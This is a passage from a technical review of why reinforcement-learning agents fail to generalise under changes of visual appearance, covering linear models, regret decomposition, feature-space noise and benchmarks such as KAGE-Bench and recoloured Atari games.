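tasks at each step, where |A| is the number of actions, ε is the permitted loss from sampling error and δ is the permitted chance of failure. (Further losses arise if the shared policy or the estimates of future reward are imperfect.) This is polynomial but not small. For 20 steps, seven actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 345,000.

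The tasks in the proof of the exponential result differ in their rewards or dynamics, so the result doesn't prove that a pure change of appearance is this hard. The counterexample by Agarwal and colleagues is closer to that case, since its tasks have identical latent dynamics and differ only in their observations.

Ye and colleagues show that a less demanding aim, finding a policy close to the best possible average over tasks, takes about as many training tasks as ordinary supervised learning takes examples. But the best average may be poor. It is one half for swapped keys with one choice. If a large loss would be unacceptable, they recommend training in an environment close to the intended one rather than training on a diverse set and hoping that the policy generalises.

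Their guarantee also assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution, so it does not cover the grey-key test. Ye and colleagues leave such cases as an open problem.

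## Why do ordinary policies fail under an unseen mapping?

Even when transfer is possible, ordinary training often produces a policy that doesn't transfer. One reason is that many policies earn the same reward in training, so the reward doesn't favour those that would also work under an unseen mapping. Researchers have also asked whether the failure arises in the encoder, which turns an observation into internal features, or in the part of the network that turns those features into actions. More recently, they have measured how an unfamiliar appearance changes the features.

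### Many policies fit one domain equally well

Song and colleagues showed the problem in a model simple enough to solve on paper. The latent state s is a list of numbers, and the observation stacks two transformed copies of it:

o = (W_c s, W_θ s).

The matrix W_c is the same in every domain, while W_θ depends on the domain θ. Neither matrix loses information, because multiplying either copy by the transpose of its matrix (W_cᵀ or W_θᵀ) gives back s exactly.

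Suppose the best action is a = P s for some matrix P. In a single domain, a policy can compute this action from either copy or from any mixture of the two:

a = α P W_cᵀ(W_c s) + (1 − α) P W_θᵀ(W_θ s) = α P s + (1 − α) P s = P s.

During training, every α gives the same action and therefore the same reward. In a new domain with matrix W_θ′, the second term becomes (1 − α) P W_θᵀ W_θ′ s, which usually makes the action wrong. Only the policy with α = 1 gives the right action in every domain.

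Training might still have found α = 1 by luck or by some built-in preference. The smallest case shows why gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting weights, doesn't find it. Let the state be one number s, let the action a change it to s + a, and let the cost be ½(s + a)², so that the best action is −s. The observation is (s, ws), where w is 1 in the training domain and −1 in the test domain. A linear policy has two weights:

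a = k₁s + k₂ws.

The training loss is ½(1 + k₁ + k₂)²s². It depends only on the sum of the weights, so each step of gradient descent changes both by the same amount until they add up to −1, and their difference never changes. In the test domain the action is (k₁ − k₂)s, which depends only on that difference, so training has no effect on what this agent does there.

| Starting weights | Weights after training | α | Action in training | Action in test | Test cost when s = 1 |
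|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | −s | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.4, −0.4 | −0.1, −0.9 | 0.1 | −s | 0.8s | 1.62 |
| −0.4, 0.4 | −0.9, −0.1 | 0.9 | −s | −0.8s | 0.02 |

All three agents perform perfectly in training. In the test, the first does nothing, the second pushes the state the wrong way and the third is nearly right. If an agent trains in both domains, the only weights with zero loss are −1 and 0, and gradient descent converges to them.

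For longer lists of numbers, Song and colleagues derive the expected cost in a randomly drawn domain. Take ten state variables, 1,000 domain-specific numbers and random starting weights with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, the expected cost is 76 after training in one domain, 50 after ten and 1 after a hundred, whereas an agent that did nothing would pay 5. Nearly all of this cost is left over from the starting weights. With starting weights of zero, the corresponding figures are 1.3, 0.05 and 0.001. (The formula assumes that the training domains are as different from one another as the geometry allows.)

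Song and colleagues then simulated the many-step version of this problem, the linear quadratic regulator. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of domain-specific inputs, so four times as many would about double it. The one-step formula doesn't predict this growth. They suggest that in the many-step problem, whose cost surface is less simple, the extra inputs lead gradient descent to worse solutions.

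Adding linear layers to the policy reduced the generalisation gap, which is surprising because a stack of linear layers can only compute what a single linear layer can. The extra layers change the path gradient descent takes, and in these experiments they led to policies with smaller overall weights. In simulated control tasks with ordinary neural networks, wider and deeper policies also often generalised better, but the benefit varied with the task and the type of network.

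### Which solution does training pick?

The same ambiguity occurs in images. For *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in small mazes. In the main experiments, the goal was a yellow line. Computers represent yellow as equal amounts of red and green, so the line appears in both the red and green channels. An agent can find it through either channel or a mixture of the two, just as the linear policy can use either copy of the state.

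The researchers then offered agents a choice between two new objects. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents went to the gem, an apparent preference for colour over shape. When the line was green, many chose the line. Given a red line and a green one, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. An agent's choice between red and green lines explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour therefore came from the channel the network happened to use.

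Most agents still moved efficiently, so their training performance did not show that they would fail under an unseen mapping. Some solutions were also rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one both moved efficiently and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

The choice is partly predictable, however. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and others with two goals in succession. They then tested every agent on 276 pairs of objects and gave each object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate them. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and features of the first goal still influenced them after training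 on the second.

Brown and Young also found that an agent learned less about a new feature when the second goal shared another feature with the first. The linear example suggests why. Learning stops once the weights add up to −1, because the actions are then right however that total is divided between the two inputs. Similarly, if the shared feature already produces the right action, little error remains from which the agent can learn the new one.

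Both sets of tests show which features the policy uses, but they don't measure a generalisation gap, because a choice between two new objects has no right answer. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests failure more directly in CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart. A PPO agent received the four real state variables and eight spurious features that correlated with the best action in training. It learned to rely partly on the spurious features and failed when they turned into noise. A second agent received only the four state variables, so the change could not affect it. But the designers had chosen those four inputs by hand, and in most tasks it is hard to know which inputs to keep.

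### The scoreboard in Sonic

The best-known example of such a shortcut in a commercial game is from 2019, when Song and colleagues trained agents on 47 levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* and tested them on 11 others. The agents earned reward by moving right. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and score in the corner, along with clouds and background textures.

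An agent that received only the scoreboard could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. When the researchers blacked out the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of 40 between runs. This is better evidence than the saliency maps, because the researchers changed the input and measured the result.

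The scoreboard explains only a small part of the failure. Blacking it out recovered only about 90 to 120 points, and the agents were still almost 4,000 points below their training reward. The test levels also had different layouts, which may explain much of the remaining loss, rather than appearance.

*Breaking Habits* (2025) discusses policy confounding, Suau and colleagues' term for when an agent's own behaviour creates a spurious correlation. This helps explain why a timer is useful in training. If an agent runs through a level the same way each time, the timer always reads 20 when it reaches a certain gap, so "jump at 20" works as well as "jump at the gap". A short delay breaks this correlation, even if the level and graphics stay the same.

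Song and colleagues also tested how many domains different networks could memorise. They gave the policy only the domain-specific part of the observation, turned into an image. No single rule could decode every domain, so a network could succeed only by memorising each one. On the linear control problem, the smallest network, with about 600,000 parameters, memorised 30 domains but not 50. Two larger networks memorised fewer. One with 622,000 parameters memorised two domains but not five, and one with 823,000 could not memorise two.

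The largest network generalised best in the researchers' other tests, so more parameters did not lead to more memorising. Song and colleagues attribute its better generalisation to its extra residual blocks, layers with a connection that skips past them. All three networks are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence of how much larger models behave.

### A bad representation or a bad action rule?

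A network can fail because its encoder no longer provides the information needed to act, or because the rest of the network misuses information that is still there. Hüyük and colleagues measure the two losses separately. Let V(ρ, π) be the expected discounted reward with encoder ρ and action rule π, and let V\* be the best value that any pair can achieve. For a trained pair ρ₀ and π₀,

recognition regret = V\* − max over π of V(ρ₀, π),

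decision regret = max over π of V(ρ₀, π) − V(ρ₀, π₀).

An agent's total loss is the sum of its recognition regret and its decision regret. Recognition regret is the loss that would remain if the agent used the best possible action rule for its existing encoder. Decision regret is the additional loss from using its actual rule instead.

Their first example has three states, shown to the agent as noisy pictures of the digits 0, 1 and 2. State 2 gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Action 1 moves the agent from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, and action 0 moves it from 2 back to 1. Any other choice leads to state 0. The best plan is to reach state 2 and then alternate between 2 and 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the return from state 0 under this plan is 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …, or 4.263.

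Suppose the encoder guesses at random 10% of the time. The best achievable value falls to 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the action rule also acts at random 10% of the time, the value falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

A second version tests a change of appearance. In training, the digits are red, green and blue, and one encoder identifies them by colour alone. In the test, all the digits are grey, so the encoder guesses at random. Starting from state 1, the old action rule gives a value of 2.360, compared with the best possible value of 4.737.

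With no information about the state, the best rule is always to take action 1, which leads to a reward every third step. Hüyük and colleagues put the value of this rule at 2.989, but the series they give, 0.9 + 0.9⁴ + …, adds up to 3.321. With that correction, the recognition regret is 1.416 and the decision regret is 0.961, so most of the loss still comes from recognition. The researchers call such a representation under-specific because it contains too little of the information the task requires.

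Another encoder ignores the digits and reads a clock in the corner of the picture. In training, the state follows a fixed sequence, so the time alone identifies it. The test starts from a different state, which shifts the sequence, and the old rule earns only 0.900. But a new rule could still use the clock to act perfectly, so the whole loss of 3.837 is decision regret. Hüyük and colleagues call this representation over-specific, meaning that it keeps irrelevant details that the action rule has come to depend on. The failure comes from the new starting state and would occur even if the digits kept their colours.

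How the loss divides between recognition regret and decision regret depends on where the researcher splits the network into an encoder and an action rule. In the two-weight example above, training from weights of zero produced a policy that averages its two inputs and reverses the sign. The policy takes the same actions in every domain whether the encoder or the action rule does the averaging. If the encoder does it, the single number it passes on is always 0 in the test domain, so no action rule can recover the state and the loss is all recognition regret. If the encoder passes on both inputs and the action rule averages them, a new action rule could use the first input alone, so the loss is all decision regret.

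### The grey maze

Hüyük and colleagues applied these measures to their MiniGrid mazes, where every key and door was grey in the test. In training, a red door was always at the north end of the wall, a green one in the centre and a blue one at the south end, so a network could learn the route from the door's position or its colour.

To divide the loss, the researchers first kept the trained encoder fixed and retrained the action rule on grey mazes. The improvement is an estimate of the decision regret. They then compared the result with that of a network trained entirely on grey mazes, and the remaining difference is an estimate of the recognition regret. This diagnosis requires training in the test domain, so it isn't a zero-shot remedy. If retraining doesn't find a nearly optimal action rule, the estimate of recognition regret will also include some decision regret.

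The researchers repeated the experiment with altered observations. In one version, they hid the real door among false doors of the same colour, so only the colour revealed the route. The table shows average losses over five runs, where the maximum loss is 1.

| Observation | Training loss | Loss with grey keys | Recognition part | Decision part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.002 | 0.911 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
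| Real door hidden | 0.070 | 0.837 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| All keys and doors recoloured grey | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Real door hidden and colours removed | 0.279 | 0.279 | 0.256 | 0.023 |
| Separate input for each object and colour | 0.002 | 0.968 | 0.536 | 0.432 |

When the observations were unaltered, most of the loss was in the action rule. The encoder responded very differently to a grey maze and a coloured one, even when the door was in the same place. When the real door was hidden, most of the loss was in the encoder, because representing anything except colour was of little use.

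The agent with neither the colour nor the real door's position lost 0.279, less than a third of what the agent with unaltered observations lost. The extra information hurt the agent with unaltered observations because its action rule had come to depend on details that the test changed.

In the last row, each pairing of object and colour had its own input, so the weights for a grey key stayed untrained. The result was no better than with MiniGrid's usual integers, so removing the numerical order of the colours was not enough to make agents ignore colour.

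For unaltered observations, the total loss is much better established than how it divides between the two parts. The parts had standard deviations of 0.388 and 0.365, and the difference between their averages is only slightly larger than its standard error. Some of the five networks may have failed mainly in the encoder.

Hüyük and colleagues also tried to prevent over-specific representations by reducing the number of encoder output channels from 64. Decision regret fell, but recognition regret rose and total regret did not improve. Colour and position both predict the route in training, so narrowing the encoder does not determine which of them it encodes.

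Replacing the encoder can help more than narrowing it. In *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (2026), fixed features from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, removed much of the agents' sensitivity to lighting, sky and object appearance, though every agent in the study still depended on surface appearance to some extent.

Hüyük and colleagues also found both kinds of failure in Pong. They added a frame counter to the screen and placed artificial images beside the game. They generated these images from the positions of the ball and paddles, so the images carried the same information as the game in a different form. When they changed how they generated the images, agents given the full screen lost 0.699, almost all of it decision regret, while agents given only the game field lost 0.006.

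Pong agents that received only the counter played almost perfectly in training, because every game went the same way. When the game started after a random delay that the counter did not record, they lost 0.954, mostly through recognition regret. The counter closely resembles the Sonic timer, but in Pong the researchers created the shortcut and could measure the resulting loss.

### How new visuals move the features

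The regrets show where reward is lost, but not how a new appearance changes the features. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined this effect on features in a simple platform game where the agent runs right and avoids obstacles.

They trained an agent with a fixed appearance and then froze its encoder, which turns each image into 256 numbers, called features. They calculated the principal components of these features across the training images. The first component is the direction in which the features vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. They then changed the background, added moving distractors or changed the agent's appearance, and measured how far the average features moved along each direction.

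To compare directions, the researchers squared the distance the average moved along each one and called the sum the mean-shift energy. If the average moves by 3 along one direction and by 1 along another, the energies are 9 and 1, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. The first ten directions accounted for 87.5% of the energy for new backgrounds, 96.1% for distractors and 85.2% for changes to the agent. The new images mostly moved the features along directions in which they already varied, though often to values that were rare in training.

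If the features had moved in a random direction, the first ten of 256 would hold only about 4% of the energy on average. But the same ten held about 88% of the variation in training, so these percentages are about what one would expect if a new background moved the features in the same proportions as ordinary changes in the agent's position.

The training images covered many positions and layouts, but the test images all showed the same latent state, so part of the measured shift could come from fixing the state rather than from the change in appearance. Comparing the test images with training-style images of that same state would isolate the effect of appearance.

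Zelezetsky and colleagues found a similar pattern in five Procgen games and in control tasks with video backgrounds. In the control tasks, the first ten directions of the trained encoder held 94% to 98% of the mean-shift energy. A frozen DINOv2 network behaved similarly under mild changes, but strong video backgrounds moved more of its features outside the first ten directions.

Along the ten leading directions, a shift in the average made up about 67% of the difference between training and test features. Changes in the shape of the distribution made up about 25%, and changes in spread made up 7%.

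### Training the policy with noisy features

Zelezetsky and colleagues turned this measurement into a training method called Latent Space Perturbation. During training, the method adds random noise to the features z before they reach the action rule:

ẑ = z + Σ pᵢ σᵢ εᵢ vᵢ.

Here vᵢ is one of the leading directions, σᵢ is the standard deviation of the training features along it, εᵢ is a random number from a normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength of the noise. If the features have a standard deviation of 5 along a direction, a strength of 0.9 adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.5. The method recalculates the directions as the encoder changes and adds no noise during testing.

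Altering features instead of pixels is an older idea. In *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertoin and Rachelson (2022) randomly swapped neighbouring positions in the encoder's last feature maps and reported better generalisation on Procgen than with other regularisation methods. Their method disturbs where features appear, whereas the newer method disturbs their size along directions chosen from the training data.

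In the platform game, performance was best at a noise strength of about 0.9 and declined when the noise was much weaker or stronger. The peak return was up to 20% higher than without the method. Adding equal noise in all 256 directions made performance worse than adding none. This doesn't prove that the choice of direction matters, because the equal noise was not scaled to the features and would overwhelm them in directions where they barely vary.

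Adding the method to PPO improved the final result and reduced the generalisation gap in all five Procgen games tested. It had the highest final reward in Bigfish and was among the best in Dodgeball and Plunder, but CTRL, a competing method, was clearly better in Heist. The researchers chose the noise strength and schedule separately for each game and reported the best settings, which may overstate the method's benefit. Procgen levels also change in layout, so these gains do not reflect visual generalisation alone.

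The researchers tested the method on two simulated robot-arm tasks from RL-ViGen, a set of tests for visual generalisation. In door opening, the average reward was about 20 with the method and 13 without it. In object lifting, the unmodified agent's performance declined after an early peak, while the modified agent did substantially better. The published settings for door opening have the noise starting at step 5 million, but the run lasts only 500,000 steps, so one of these figures is presumably a misprint.

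On both Procgen and RL-ViGen, the method added noise along one direction. That direction can carry information the agent needs as well as irrelevant appearance. In Heist, moving the features along it changed the agent's actions far more than in the other games, and a lower noise strength worked best. But the lower strength also worked best in Bigfish, where the policy was much less sensitive, so across the five games sensitivity is only loosely related to the best noise strength.

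Colour inversion shows a clearer limit of the method. It replaces each intensity c with 255 − c, so red becomes cyan and black becomes white. This moved the features outside the leading training directions. The method still did better than the unmodified agent, but by a smaller margin. Training with noise along familiar directions does little to prepare a policy for changes that move the features in other directions.

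### Which explanations compete?

The ambiguity of training concerns how a network comes to depend on colour, and the movement of features concerns what happens inside the network when the colour changes. Both can apply to the same policy. In the linear model, for example, training can leave a policy with α = 0.5, which depends on the domain-specific input, so a new domain changes the value the policy computes.

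For any particular loss, recognition regret and decision regret add up to a fixed total, so the more of the loss one explains, the less remains for the other. Different networks can still fail in different ways, as happened in the versions of the grey maze.

The feature measurements show that the features stay within familiar directions, but not whether a better action rule could recover the loss, so they don't establish decision regret. Suppose one feature is 0 when the agent faces a key and 1 when it faces a door. If grey objects change these values to 1 and 2, a new action rule can still tell the key from the door, but if both values become 0.5, no rule can. Both changes move the feature along the same direction, but only the first loss is recoverable without changing the encoder.

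Adding noise to the features during training can help only when the features still contain the information the policy needs. The noise makes the action rule more tolerant of changes in the features. In the maze where colour was the only clue to the door's position, a more tolerant rule could not have recovered that position, because it was missing from the features.

Researchers also disagree about which features a network will learn to use. Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced much of this to colour channels and random seeds, while Brown and Young found a consistent bias towards shape and a lasting effect of earlier goals. Both findings can be right for the mazes studied, but a designer who wants to predict a policy's behaviour under a new mapping needs to know how much of the feature use is systematic, which cannot be determined from the training reward.

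## How is the gap measured, and which changes of appearance widen it most?

To find out which features a policy relies on, researchers change what the agent sees and measure how much its performance drops. KAGE-Bench changes one aspect of the picture at a time. Colour filters and lighting effects reduced a standard agent's successes by more than 80%, while changing the appearance of the agent's own figure reduced them by 21%. This ranking depends on the score used, the training images and the game. In some Atari games, recolouring the player's figure is enough to ruin the agent's play.

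### Which causes each design can separate

CoinRun, like the other Procgen games, changes layout and appearance together, so a lower score on new levels could come from either change. A good score can also mislead. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) point to CoinRun agents that had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, despite the variety in their training.

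Kirk and colleagues argue that purely procedural benchmarks limit how precise research can be, because researchers can really only choose the number of training seeds. They can't change the colours while keeping the layout, or decide how far the test colours should be from the training ones.

A benchmark with a separate control for each factor lets researchers test different kinds of generalisation individually. Suppose a designer trains an agent on red keys in small rooms and green keys in large ones. A red key in a large room is a new combination of familiar parts, while a grey key has a colour that never appeared in training. An agent may cope with one and fail on the other, and a benchmark that varied levels only by random seed would mix the two cases. Kirk and colleagues recommend combining controlled factors with procedural generation, which is often the only good way to produce very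 different layouts.

In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional game, the agent climbs a tower whose floors get harder, and the game can draw each floor in one of five visual themes. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations*, Pleines, Jitsev and colleagues (2020) trained PPO agents on 100 towers in the Ancient, Industrial and Modern themes, then tested them on five new towers in all five themes.

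The agents reached floor 8.66 on average in the training towers. They reached about floor 6 in new towers with familiar themes, but averaged only 1.15 and 0.93 floors in the unseen Moorish and Future themes. New layouts thus lowered the result by two or three floors, and new themes lowered it by about five more. The first five floors contain no special puzzles, so most agents in the unseen themes were failing at basic navigation.

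This result separates the effect of appearance from that of layout, but it doesn't show which part of a theme caused the drop in performance. Appearance mattered even among the training themes. One puzzle requires two precise jumps to reach a key, and the agents solved it in about a third of attempts in the Industrial and Modern themes but never in the Ancient one, where nearly everything is brown. The study also had only three training runs. Obstacle Tower ran at about 50 steps per second on the researchers' machine, which made larger experiments slow.

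Two other benchmarks keep a simulated control task fixed and change only the image. The DMControl Generalization Benchmark recolours the scene or plays a video behind the robot. The Distracting Control Suite has separate settings for distractions such as object colour and camera angle. According to Cherepanov and colleagues, this suite covers few visual factors, and broad comparisons take a lot of computation because of its simulator. RL-ViGen covers a wider range of tasks, with walking, object handling, navigation and driving, but some of its tests change the layout or the robot's body as well as the image.

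| Benchmark | What changes in the test | What a lower score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun and the rest of Procgen | Layout and looks together | Trouble with new levels, for whatever reason |
| Obstacle Tower, unseen theme | The whole visual style | Trouble with the style, but not with which part of it |
| DMControl Generalization Benchmark | Colours or a video background | Trouble with recolouring or with moving backgrounds |
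| Distracting Control Suite | Colours, camera angle and similar distractions | Trouble with a chosen distraction, if the others stay off |
| RL-ViGen | Textures, lighting, viewpoint, layout or the robot's body | Depends on the test, since some change more than the image |
| KAGE-Bench | One aspect of the picture | Trouble with that aspect |

### How KAGE-Bench works

The game in KAGE-Bench is a simple platformer in which the agent runs to the right and jumps over steps in the ground. The agent sees one colour image of 128 by 128 pixels at a time and has no memory. Cherepanov and colleagues defined 34 pairs of training and test settings with identical physics and rewards, and grouped them into six visual axes. Most pairs change a single property, but one changes both shape and colour by turning a teal circle into a pink line.

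For each pair, the researchers trained ten PPO agents for 25 million steps each, using a convolutional network, the usual type for images. They tested every agent at intervals on both settings, with 128 episodes each time. The whole benchmark took about 500 GPU hours, which is practical only because the game can run at up to 33 million steps per second.

An episode of this game lasts 500 steps, and a perfect run covers about 500 pixels. The agent succeeds if it covers at least 490, so it can waste only about ten steps. Its success rate can therefore fall almost to zero while it still covers most of the course.

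Under the default settings, return adds 0.2 points for each new pixel and subtracts 0.1 for each step, 5 for each step without horizontal movement and 10 for each jump. A full run earns 50 points before jump penalties. The best agents finish at about −10, which matches a full run with six jumps and no other mistakes.

### Which changes cost the most

The table gives the averages for each axis. The loss of success is relative, so a fall from 0.80 to 0.40 counts as 50%.

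| Axis | Pairs | Success, training → test | Loss of success | Loss of distance | Fall in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters (brightness, hue, noise and others) | 9 | 0.83 → 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% | 448 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 → 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% | 501 |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 → 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% | 161 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 → 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% | 818 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 → 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% | 129 |
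| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 → 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% | 116 |

Filters widen the gap most when it is measured by success rate, but backgrounds widen it most by distance and by return. Under a filter, the typical agent keeps running but wastes more than its ten spare steps, so it doesn't reach the end in time. On an unfamiliar background, some agents barely move.

The background average also combines two different groups. In five of the ten pairs, the agents trained on plain black backgrounds, and their success fell from 0.91 to 0.03 on average. In the other five, they trained on several colours or on pictures, and success fell only from 0.89 to 0.83. If the benchmark had contained only the agents trained on black backgrounds, background would have been the worst axis by every measure in the table.

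Agents trained on a black background and tested on a purple one lost 92.2% of their successes. Black-trained agents lost 98.9% when tested on a mixture of purple, lime and indigo, while agents trained on red, green and blue lost only 18.8% on the same three colours. Variety in training can't fully explain the difference, because agents trained with a single picture as background lost only 9.6% when a different picture replaced it. Black may be an unusually poor training background. The network receives a black pixel as three zeros, so the background has no direct effect on the first layer until the test, just as the unused colour inputs in MiniGrid's one-hot code have none.

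New objects reduced the agent's performance little unless it could confuse them with its own figure. A skeleton agent performed no worse when characters of 27 kinds stood around the level. Skeletons that stayed in view as the camera moved reduced its performance by 31.4%, compared with 14.4% for a mixture of characters that also stayed in view. Seven moving shapes identical to the agent reduced performance by 92.0%, although the distance covered fell by only 12.8%.

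Changing the agent's appearance had a much smaller effect. Turning a teal circle pink reduced performance by 14.1%, and swapping a skeleton for a clown reduced it by 8.3%. One possible explanation for both results is that the network locates the agent as a bright shape against a dark background. A pink circle would then work as well as a teal one, but seven similar circles would make it hard for the network to distinguish the agent from the others.

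The filters that altered colour throughout the image were especially damaging. A hue shift of 180°, which replaces every colour with its opposite, caused a 98.8% drop. Removing all colour lowered success from 1.00 to 0.02, though the agents still covered 87% of their former distance. Making the image coarser but keeping its colours caused a drop of only 34.3%. These agents seem to depend more on colour than on fine detail.

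The hue shift probably combined several changes that other axes make separately. The game's platforms are cyan by default, and the opposite of cyan is red. The one layout pair changes the platforms from cyan to red, and this lowered performance by 62.8%. If the hue test used the default platforms, it made the same change and also recoloured the agent's figure.

Cherepanov and colleagues warn against reading the table as a general ranking. They chose the pairs after a trial run with the same kind of PPO agent, aiming to include both severe and mild cases, so each average partly reflects their selection. The result for layout colour comes from a single pair. Individual comparisons, such as the one between two groups of agents tested on the same new backgrounds, are better evidence than the ranking of the axes.

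### How a score can mislead

Average return can rise even when agents finish the task far less often. With color jitter, a filter that changes the colours at random on every step, the average distance rose by 3.4% while success fell from 0.80 to 0.07. The likely reason is that some agents had never learned the game and got stuck, and the flickering image varied their actions enough to free them. The competent agents, meanwhile, wasted too many steps to succeed.

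Cherepanov and colleagues tested a policy that ignores the screen and presses "right" and "jump" on every step. It succeeded in 59% of episodes, which beats the trained agents' average test success on five of the six axes, although for distractors the difference is within the margin of error. Because the policy ignores the screen, its generalisation gap is zero. But it loses 10 points for each of its 500 jumps, so its return is about −5,000, worse than the −3,892 of an agent that acts at random. Success rate alone would make this policy look competent, and return alone would not show that it often reaches the end.

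Agents that fail in both domains also have a small gap. Several of the more elaborate methods that Cherepanov and colleagues tried never learned the game, succeeding in about 1% of training episodes, yet they would have topped a ranking by gap alone.

Failed runs also affect the averages for plain PPO. For several pairs, training success was 0.70 with a standard error of 0.15, which is what seven perfect runs and three complete failures would give. Suppose an unfamiliar filter halves the success of every competent agent. With ten competent agents the gap is 0.50, but with seven it is only 0.35, because the three failed agents score zero with or without the filter. The relative loss is 50% in both cases, which is a good reason to report it, although it becomes unreliable when training success is close to zero.

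The choice of which checkpoint, or saved version of the policy, to score can inflate the result. Cherepanov and colleagues tested each agent every 300 updates, about five times per training run, and kept the best value of each measure. Suppose an agent's test success at five checkpoints is 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.15. Its score would be 0.40, although the finished policy achieves 0.15 and the average is 0.20. A designer without access to the test domain could not know to keep the fourth version.

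The researchers deliberately took the maximum, to see whether an agent could close the gap at any point in training. This makes the severe results more convincing, since the agents failed even with generous scoring. The mild results deserve more caution, because an agent that lost 14.1% at its best checkpoint may have lost considerably more at its last. Researchers would ordinarily compute a zero-shot score from the final policy or from a checkpoint chosen by its results on the training domains.

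When a test mixes familiar and new background colours, the score can fall as colours are added even if each new colour is no harder than the last, because the familiar background makes up less of the test. In one experiment, agents trained on a black background were tested on black and white backgrounds in equal numbers, then on black, white and red, and so on up to five colours. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on black and never on any other colour would score 0.45, 0.30, 0.23 and 0.18 on these tests.

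### Augmentation on the hardest pairs

Cherepanov and colleagues also tried several augmentation methods on eight of the hardest pairs. The most successful, cutout colour, covers random rectangles of the training images with random colours. PPO agents trained this way succeeded in every training episode and did better than plain PPO on seven of the eight tests. The table gives test success for five of the pairs.

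| Change in the test | Plain PPO | PPO with cutout colour |
|---|---|---|
| Seven shapes identical to the agent | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Four added lights | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Higher brightness | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Hue shift of 180° | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Red platforms instead of cyan | 0.32 | 0.04 |

Cutout colour also helped when a noisy background replaced the black one, giving a return of −304 compared with −1,979 without it. Even so, most of the loss of success remained in all five pairs above.

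Red platforms were the exception, and cutout colour made that result much worse. A possible reason is that the training images contained many coloured rectangles that had no effect on the game. An agent could learn to ignore these and treat only cyan blocks as ground, so it would ignore red platforms too.

Part of the improvement may have causes other than augmentation. The cutout agents ran on different software from the plain PPO agents, and they also learned the training task more reliably. The researchers also picked these pairs because plain PPO did badly on them, so any other method was more likely to look better.

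The other four methods failed to learn the game. These were PPO with random cropping and resizing, and CURL, DrQ and SVEA, three established methods for learning from images. Cherepanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the shifting and cropping of the training images. In a platformer, the agent has to judge its distance from the next step to time a jump, and these alterations change or remove the position information it needs. PPO with cropping failed even though it belongs to a different family of learning algorithms from the other three, which supports the researchers' explanation.

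### Recoloured Atari games

Atari games are a useful check on these results because their makers didn't design them to test generalisation. Their source code isn't public, so the HackAtari software changes the games by editing the console's memory. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars. Setting them all to zero turns every car black without changing how the cars move.

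Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on the original *Freeway* and tested them on a version in which all the cars were the same colour. The agents' average score fell from 31.4 to 24.6. Agents trained on the recoloured version scored 32.7, so it wasn't harder to learn. Human players improved from 21.7 to 29.3, but they had practised on the original first, and the study required only three players per game.

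*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) later reported a larger test. Many of its game variations alter the rules or how objects move, but several change colours. The table shows scores for three algorithms. DQN learns to predict the future reward of each action, and IMPALA is a method for large-scale training, used here with a more complex network than DQN's. Each score is the average of the middle half of the scores from 30 episodes.

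| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| *Breakout*, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| *Breakout*, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| *Freeway*, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| *RiverRaid*, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |

In the two *Breakout* tests, the effect of recolouring depended on which objects changed. The player has to follow the ball and move the paddle under it, and recolouring those two objects left the PPO agents unable to play. Recolouring the blocks, which fill far more of the screen, did not make the agents play worse.

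The maze game *Amidar* shows a similar contrast when figures change instead of colours. The PPO agents' score fell from 1,052 to 271 when a paint roller replaced the player's figure, but was 1,313 when pigs replaced the enemies. A DQN variant called i-DQN showed the opposite pattern. Its score fell from 666 to 529 with the new player figure and to 70 with the new enemies.

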